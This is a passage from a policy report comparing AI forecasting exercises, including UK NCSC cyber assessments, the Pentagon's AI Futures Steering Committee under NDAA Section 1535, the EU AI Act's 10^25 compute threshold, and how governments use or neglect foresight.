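| 18 months | 5 times | 14 times |
| 32 months (May 2025 to the end of 2027) | 16 times | 112 times |

AISI does not present its trend as a forecast, and longer time horizons do not translate directly into more damage. But a judgement about what AI cannot yet do is clearly at risk of becoming outdated if the ability it depends on may grow tenfold before the next paper.

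Judgements about which weaknesses attackers will use have lasted better. Horne said in November 2026 that AI let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, but had not created new ways to attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC also considers AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals. A company that followed the 2025 advice to install security fixes quickly would have been working on the right problem, but Haigh now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

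NCSC also comments on AI and cyberattacks between assessments. In a June 2026 speech, its chief executive said NCSC expected attackers in 2028 to use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On 1 December, four weeks after the latest assessment, NCSC published a blog post by Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

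These updates can warn people quickly, but readers also need to know which earlier judgements have changed. A short, dated note could change a claim from "unlikely" to "likely" and give the reason. AISI's tests would be good triggers for such notes. If NCSC had agreed in 2025 to review its view of automation when a model first completed one of the simulated networks, the review would have been due about half a year before the next full assessment.

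### Guidance, money and law

The papers' influence is easiest to trace in official advice. NCSC used the 2024 assessment to urge organisations and individuals to adopt protective measures, according to its press release. AISI now passes its measurements to NCSC, which uses them in advice to businesses. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the two bodies jointly explained how defenders can use AI.

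Timing weakens claims that the 2025 paper had wider influence. When NCSC launched it, the agency pointed to a code of practice for securing AI systems, which will form the basis of a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. But the government had announced that code earlier in the year. Crowell & Moring's *AI and Cybersecurity Under the Spotlight* (2025) records that the government published a voluntary code for software security on the same day as the assessment. The published paper can't have prompted either code, although officials may have seen the intelligence behind it beforehand.

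The largest spending announcement came on 24 October 2026, ten days before the latest assessment. Infosecurity Magazine lists £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre that will track vulnerabilities, £120 million more for AISI, £40 million for a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents and £24 million for public-sector defences. This fits NCSC's 2025 judgement that security "at scale" would become more important. However, by then ministers could also draw on AISI's test results and the PHP emergency, and published accounts do not show how much the assessments influenced the spending.

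Legislation has moved more slowly. The government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024, six months after NCSC's first assessment. The bill would extend regulation to new sectors and give the government more powers, and techUK calls it the biggest update to British cyber rules in years. techUK was still describing it as a bill in November 2026, by which time preparing the law had taken longer than the two years the first assessment covered.

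## Laws that depend on foresight: the Pentagon's AI committee and the EU's compute threshold

Legislators in the United States and the European Union have written foresight about AI into law. Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to study where AI is heading and report by a set date. The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. That threshold reflects a view of AI from 2023, and it applies until somebody changes it.

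### What Section 1535 requires

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened through the annual defence law. Section 1535 of the law for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026.

The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names 13 officials as members. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The others are the seconds-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the Pentagon and from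 defence innovation centres, but no seat is reserved for an independent AI researcher or a forecaster.

The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), over several time horizons. These technologies include frontier models, agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure that future systems will need. The committee must also assess the direction of AI development by America's adversaries, including any attempt to build AGI, and develop defences against their use of advanced AI.

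The committee must also use these forecasts to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones and work out how such systems would affect commanders. It has to produce a strategy for adopting them, with guardrails, ways for people to override the AI, resource needs and measurable goals. The members must meet at least once every three months. Their report to Congress, with a public version, is due by 31 January 2027, and this section of the law expires on 31 December 2027.

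An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), had the same deadlines and end date but required only an account of AI's "current trajectory". Congress later added the forecasting requirement and the quarterly meetings, and dropped the bill's definition of AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed people "across most cognitive tasks".

Without a definition of AGI, readers must supply their own. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* borrowed one from IBM that sets a much higher standard, requiring AI to match people at any task. If the committee reports that AGI is likely by some year, Congress will need to know which definition it used. The LEAP forecasting panel avoided this problem by specifying the share of professionals AI must outperform and the maximum cost.

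### No public sign of a meeting

No public record up to early December 2026 shows that the Pentagon has formed the committee or that the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA* that there was no such record as of 30 June either. They add that this is not necessarily a cause for concern, because the Pentagon does not have to announce either event. Congress was stricter about reporting in Section 1533, which creates a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models and requires a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone.

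There is little indirect evidence. In March Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. On 14 May Cameron Stanley, who as chief digital and AI officer is a committee member by law, gave a House subcommittee a *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). It covers targeting software, drones, data centres and seven priority projects, but not the committee. The omission proves little, because the hearing was mainly about current programmes.

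In a letter published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Banks asks more precise questions than those in the law. For example, he asks how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese frontier models before their release, and which signs, such as power use, cooling or chip shipments, would reveal a secret data centre. The committee could answer the first question with forecasts that anyone could score within months, such as a range for the next leading Chinese model's result on a benchmark. It would then have a track record by the time it expires.

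Basumallik and colleagues see two ways the committee could fail. It has no staff or budget of its own, so its busy members may hand the work to subordinates who avoid difficult disagreements. It may also meet only three or four times before the report is due. They note that some similar committees have spurred the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, while others have mostly sent signals to Congress.

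Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that another Pentagon AI council, the Responsible AI Working Council, held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said this was because of other priorities. By February 2026, the division responsible for the council had filled three of its ten posts, and the council still had no charter specifying how often it should meet. Section 1535 at least sets a minimum number of meetings for the new committee.

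A late report would matter less if the committee updated its forecasts afterwards, but the law does not require a second report. The committee ends eleven months after the report is due. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks AI can finish would become about eight times longer in that period. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would instead make preparing for AGI part of the continuing work of Stanley's office.

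### Two American precedents

Congress once had its own office for looking ahead, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created by law in 1972 to advise its committees on the likely effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to computing. It usually set out policy options without choosing one. Critics complained that the studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work, and in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of its work.

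The second precedent, which had no legal force, was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report the Obama White House published in October 2016. It recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor AI, regularly tell senior officials about progress towards milestones, and revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. Companies would warn the government when a milestone was near. The report suggested repeated expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and analysis of papers and patents to anticipate change, and researchers have since tried all of these on AI.

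The same report predicted that general AI was at least decades away and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little influence on current policy. Regular milestone reports would have given officials reasons to revisit that view as language models improved. The administration left office three months after the report, and although the subcommittee survived, no public series of milestone reports followed.

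The Pentagon committee has a legal deadline, which the 2016 proposal lacked, but it doesn't have the dedicated staff and money that the Office of Technology Assessment had for two decades. The Office failed because it lost its funding, and the 2016 proposal failed because it depended on officials who soon left, rather than because of wrong forecasts in either case.

### The EU's line at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for models that could serve thousands of uses. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023.

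Every developer of such a model must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, although open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

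A developer can work this out before training starts. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manage 40% of that speed in practice (these figures are invented):

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

The developer would reach 10²⁵ after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100,000 such chips, it would need only three days.

The threshold was close to the frontier when negotiators chose it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said at the time that it covered the most advanced models, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The drafters did not expect the number to last. Article 51, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

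Many more models have crossed the line since then, but outsiders can't get an exact count because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI had listed more than 30 by June 2025. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a blog post by the compliance company Tech Jacks Solutions, also gives Epoch AI's count as more than 30 in May 2026, but another of the company's posts gives it as 12 in April. The gap is too large to be a month's growth, so the two posts probably relay counts of different things. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), tens more models were likely, as of April, to cross the line within months.

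This increase was predictable. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI assumed much larger runs in its projections to 2030. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run will be a fifth of the largest run after one year, a 25th after two and a 125th after three.

### Capable models below the line

The threshold now covers some models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy posted by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model, as an exception, poses no such risk, but it has to persuade the Commission.

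The opposite error, missing a capable model below the threshold, is more serious because the extra duties do not automatically apply to it. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many operations two years later.

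DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows the effect. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of pieces of text it learns from. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each piece and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, yet the model scored 88.5% on the MMLU exams, slightly more than the original GPT-4. A month later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model based on V3.

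Computing power used after training creates a different gap. The Act counts all the computing power developers use to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and making artificial training data, but not what the model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o3 solved more of the ARC-AGI puzzles when it had far more computing power per run, and none of the extra would have counted towards the 10²⁵ threshold. The drafters named better algorithms and hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, but neither fully covers this shift, because the Act's total leaves out the computing power used to answer questions.

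### Ways to update the threshold

The Commission can correct these errors without passing a new law.

| Tool | Who acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object | Changes the threshold for every developer or adds benchmarks and other indicators |
| Designation | The Commission | Places one model in the systemic-risk group, even if it is below the line |
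| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | Prompts the Commission to consider designating a model |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. Parliament and the governments normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. However, changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. Raising it to 10²⁶ would put older models below the threshold but make it easier for efficient new ones to stay below it too. Lowering it to 3 × 10²⁴ would put DeepSeek-V3 above it, along with many weaker models.

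Designation fits cases like V3 better, because the Commission can consider a model's test results, the size and quality of its training data and how many people use it. But officials have to notice the model first, which the scientific panel is meant to help with. Uuk describes a panel of 60 independent experts, mainly from universities, public research and civil society, who cannot have ties to AI companies. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has more than 125 staff. The EU has far more capacity than Congress gave the Pentagon committee, though a panel without company insiders may learn late about unreleased models.

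The Commission has been slow to use the first tool. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Better criteria would have been a more lasting fix, since regulators could use them to assess ability directly. As of April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one.

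The threshold now has legal force. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in July, but the changes mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses and did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

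Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, takes this history as proof that European law can adapt to new technology. It is good evidence that a law can adapt while it is being negotiated, since ChatGPT led politicians to add a whole chapter to the draft. Changing a threshold that companies already plan around is harder, and the EU has not yet done it.

### Duty or number?

A duty to look ahead is useful for changes that nobody can yet measure. No legislator in 2023 could have chosen a sensible limit for the computing power used by reasoning models, which did not yet exist as products. The Pentagon committee can add any technology it considers relevant, compare several possible futures and change its mind without a vote in Congress. It can also study military effects and adversaries' plans, which nobody could learn from a count of operations.

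But this kind of duty produces only a report. If the committee never meets, or writes a bland report, no company or commander has to do anything differently, and outsiders may not find out for months. Even a good report has to compete with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which Kraus quotes as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A fixed compute threshold works even when people disagree about how AI will develop. A developer knows in advance whether it will cross the threshold, and a regulator does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before asking for safety tests. The threshold still applies if officials are busy or a new government loses interest, which is how the two American precedents ended. Its failures are also easier to see, since anyone can identify an outdated model above the threshold or a capable one below it.

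A forecast written into law keeps its legal force after the evidence has changed. The EU based its threshold on the assumption that training compute would remain a good indicator of a model's capability, but each gain in efficiency makes it a worse one. The threshold is tolerable as a first screening because the Commission can exempt individual models or add others, but it would already be too crude as the only test.

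Congress set a date for the Pentagon's forecast but tied no decision to it, while the EU tied decisions to its threshold but set no date for revising it; Article 51 calls for updates only "when necessary". Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them. An expiring threshold would be riskier, because a deadlock could leave the EU with no automatic test. A safer option would be to keep the threshold in force and require the Commission to publish a yearly review. The Commission would list models that the threshold wrongly included or missed, and either change the number or explain why not.

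## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine exercises range from questionnaires about the next thirty years to a number in European law. This comparison is current as of December 2026.

| Case | Method | Forecast window | Can it be scored? | Error so far | Documented effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's surveys | Delphi | 30 years | Partly, because topics are vague | Too late on language and software | Source material for science plans |
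| Monitoring papers | Counts, citation clusters and expert scans | 2–5 years | Growth forecasts, yes | Most flagged topics did not take off | No known decision |
| AI researchers | Survey with probabilities | Decades | Roughly | Too late on mathematics and research, too early on some robotics | Widely cited, but no known decision |
| Contests | Scored probabilities | Months to eight years, some longer | Yes | Too low on language and mathematics | Officials took part, but no known decision |
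| METR's trend | Extrapolation | 1–6 years | Yes | First trend line too slow | Helped build support for slowing AI |
| Kokotajlo's stories | Dated scenarios | 2–5 years | Partly | Too fast for 2025, possibly too slow by late 2026 | Political attention |
| British and OECD sets | Contrasting scenarios | 4–7 years | Hardly | Slowest scenarios soon out of date | One described use, in health |
| NCSC | Intelligence judgements | About 2 years | Partly, because terms are undefined | Mostly right, with automation in doubt | Security advice |
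| American and EU laws | Duty to forecast, and a compute threshold | Several years, and no end date | Committee not yet, threshold by its misses | Threshold catches old models and misses efficient ones | Binding duties in the EU, no sign of a meeting in the US |

### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Forecasts of inputs, such as chips and electricity, have the firmest basis. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates and economic forecasts as weak ones. Their ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it has been. Investment probably deserves a lower rating. As they note, the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, and a company may invest mainly because it fears falling behind a rival.

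Forecasts of capabilities have often been too low, while forecasts of effects on society have been wrong in both directions. This is partly because people use one date for three events: a capability first exists in a laboratory, then enters products and workplaces, and later changes productivity, jobs or security. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

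The delay between these events varies widely. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to raise productivity across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory, and Danish data up to early 2024 showed minimal economic effects from language models.

### Direction, order and dates

Nearly every method got the direction of change right, but so would a simple assumption that AI would improve. Expected dates for advanced AI have also moved earlier, both in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers and on Metaculus, where the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

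Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement between independent methods as meaningful. But the methods are less independent than they look, because researchers, superforecasters and people who bet on AI all revise their forecasts after seeing the same new models. Their agreement is good evidence that informed people have changed their minds, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

Japan's experts and the AI researchers also misjudged the order in which capabilities would arrive. Planners often need to know that order, because a government with money to prepare for only one of two changes gains little from knowing that both will come.

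### Scoring and updating

The exercises that governments demonstrably use are harder to score than the contests. Contests keep the strictest scores, but nobody has traced a minister's decision to one. NISTEP's loosely worded surveys have long fed into Japan's science plans, and NCSC turns its judgements into security advice. A likely reason is that NISTEP and NCSC each work for a known user with a known task, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Scores are still valuable to such users, who can't otherwise tell whether a confident forecast is a good one.

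Most official exercises also change more slowly than AI does. The latest AI Impacts results appeared 21 months after the survey. In that time, METR's time horizons would grow eightfold if they doubled every seven months, its first estimate, and 57-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months, its latest. The annual International AI Safety Report needed two interim updates in late 2025. While Sarma and colleagues were writing, four companies released major models within 25 days.

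Frequent updates cause problems too. A ministry cannot redesign its training programmes every time a forecast moves by three years, as Eli Lifland's did between August and November 2026. It needs a plan that changes slowly, along with a few measurements it checks often.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasters have underestimated AI so often since 2021 that many people treat it as a rule. These forecasts were too high or too early:

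| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Japan's experts, 1977: people program computers by voice by 1996 | Common only in the 2020s |
| AI researchers, 2016: robots fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022 | Still usually slower |
| Contest entrants, 2021: 70.4% on altered images by June 2022 | 66.6% |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda shapes much of America's political news in 2024 | No evidence of it on that scale |
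| CSET's model: selected research topics grow extremely fast | About 10% did |
| *AI 2027*: progress during 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions of human-level AI, in which people tended to put it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The date in a typical forecast from 1980 would have passed by 2005. Some forecasters have also moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo did in 2025. In October of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was a decade away.

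The large underestimates mostly concern digital tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Overestimates are more common for physical skills, public behaviour and the use of AI outside the laboratory. The contest on altered images doesn't fit this pattern, but the error there was small. Moving every forecast date earlier would therefore be a poor correction, because it would make the overestimates worse.

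### Limits common to every method

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can calculate who is good at predicting when it will. Sarma and colleagues add that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. This objection is weaker for narrow questions, because contests have already settled dozens of them.

Definitions cause a separate problem. The review lists eight meanings of AGI and related terms, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research. A forecasting site has to choose a definition it can check, which is usually easier to meet and so makes the forecast date earlier. In 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied widely with the definition they used and how much time they thought they had.

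Forecasters also depend on the companies whose progress they predict. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test used in several forecasts, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed from the one it released. The review also depends on AI companies, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its text. The researchers checked every reference and corrected errors, including citations of nonexistent papers.

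Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The industry then planned around it, and companies kept pace with it because they expected their competitors to. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may similarly bring it closer by attracting money and talent.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If the NCSC predicts more attacks on unpatched systems and companies patch their systems in response, the attacks may never come, and a scorer would count a useful warning as an error. Such effects are plausible in several of the nine cases, but no study has measured one.

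### A trigger worked through

Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree on triggers for reassessing their plans. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any assumption of slow progress, but would not automatically set off a policy.

The right evidence to act on depends on the policy. Security agencies should respond to a model's capabilities before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before helping displaced workers, but only if they have already built the benefit and retraining systems, which takes years.

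The review does not say who would have to act in its two examples. A complete trigger could look like this invented British one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of software task that any model on sale completes with 80% success, on unpublished tests |
| Threshold | 17 hours |
| Responsible body | AISI runs the tests every quarter, and the Department for Education must respond |
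| Action | Within 60 days, the department keeps or changes its plans for training programmers and publishes its reasons |

The threshold follows from how long the department needs. Suppose it wants new courses ready when AI can do projects that take a person a month (167 hours), and needs 12 months to prepare them. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the department has to start at:

167 / 2^(12/D) hours

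That is 51 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 17 hours if it is 3.6 months. Using 17 hours is safer, because if progress turned out slow, the department would have about 23 months instead of 12.

If METR's May 2026 result of just over three hours at 80% success kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the threshold in early 2027. The best model had almost reached the threshold at 50% success in May, so officials would have to set the success rate in advance. AISI would also need enough tasks longer than 17 hours, which METR lacked in May, and would have to keep them secret so that developers could not train on them. A false alarm would take some weeks of staff time and do far less harm than a mistaken cut in training places.

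### Why governments leave foresight unused

*Understanding Foresight-Policy Interactions* (Priebe, Veit and Warnke, 2024) studied the German federal government through interviews with 31 civil servants in 2021 and 2022. The government had 35 officials working mainly on foresight and spent more than €10 million a year on it, so a lack of money alone was not the obstacle.

Priebe and colleagues use the term "loose ends" for foresight work that is done but not connected to a decision. A large part of the problem was that new developments often fall between ministries, each of which guards its own territory. One official called foresight a "king without a kingdom". Another was that urgent business displaced anything without an immediate use. Foresight staff also had weak links to the people drafting laws, and no rule required anyone to consider their results.

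Most of the officials had worked with foresight themselves, so they may have been more willing to blame the ministries than the quality of the studies. The research also did not measure effects on decisions. But *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight* (Monteiro and Dal Borgo, 2023), an OECD working paper, found similar barriers in many countries and too little evaluation for foresight teams to learn what works. In Ireland, officials saw foresight as a "side of the desk activity". UNPOG's *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), a United Nations brief, concluded that most government foresight units remain isolated from core decisions.

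Spain offers a more hopeful example. Its foresight office held more than forty workshops for a report on the country in 2050 and sent copies to over 300 senior officials. By the office's own account, this process helped bring similar approaches into the legislative programme.

A legal duty is one possible remedy, but many of the German officials feared that binding rules would produce a "paper tiger". The Pentagon's AI committee also risks becoming one.

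Some neglect of foresight is deliberate, and better accuracy would not solve it. Meyer argues in *Why intelligence based foresight has lacked impact* that decision-makers find ways to keep unwelcome foresight from surfacing when it exposes weaknesses they feel unable to pay to fix or defend politically. The European Environment Agency finds that scenarios have less impact when they identify threats with no workable response. Priebe and colleagues find that officials in a negotiation tend to pick out the findings that support their existing position.

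Attaching each warning to a policy choice would help more. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change under different policies. To take an invented example, if forecasters estimated that a £50 million programme would reduce the chance of an event from 20% to 12%, a minister could decide whether the reduction was worth the money.

### Institutional reform and resilience

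Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on predicting when advanced AI will arrive. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. They therefore want to reform institutions and build resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it), which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

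Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Optimists expect AI to cure most diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptics' point and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. This work is useful whether AI finds promising drugs in 2027 or 2032. Similarly, a hospital that can keep treating patients without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack in any year.

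Their approach still needs some foresight. The claim that organisations will set the pace is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expected transformative economic effects to take decades. If those effects come sooner, unhurried reforms will finish too late. The same essay makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of AI that improves itself.

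To get it, they plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers outright, although a conference had accepted a lightly edited AI-written paper in 2025. A government using such tests as a warning would need to keep the standard of review constant.

The case for relying on slow adoption is weakest in security. A criminal group can use a new model without a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce, while the hospital it attacks may need months to replace old software, which gives the attacker an advantage. Security agencies therefore need forecasts of what models will be able to do over the next year or two, even under a strategy of resilience. Labour ministries and medical regulators can rely more on watching how quickly employers and hospitals adopt AI, if they have already begun the reforms that take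 a long time.
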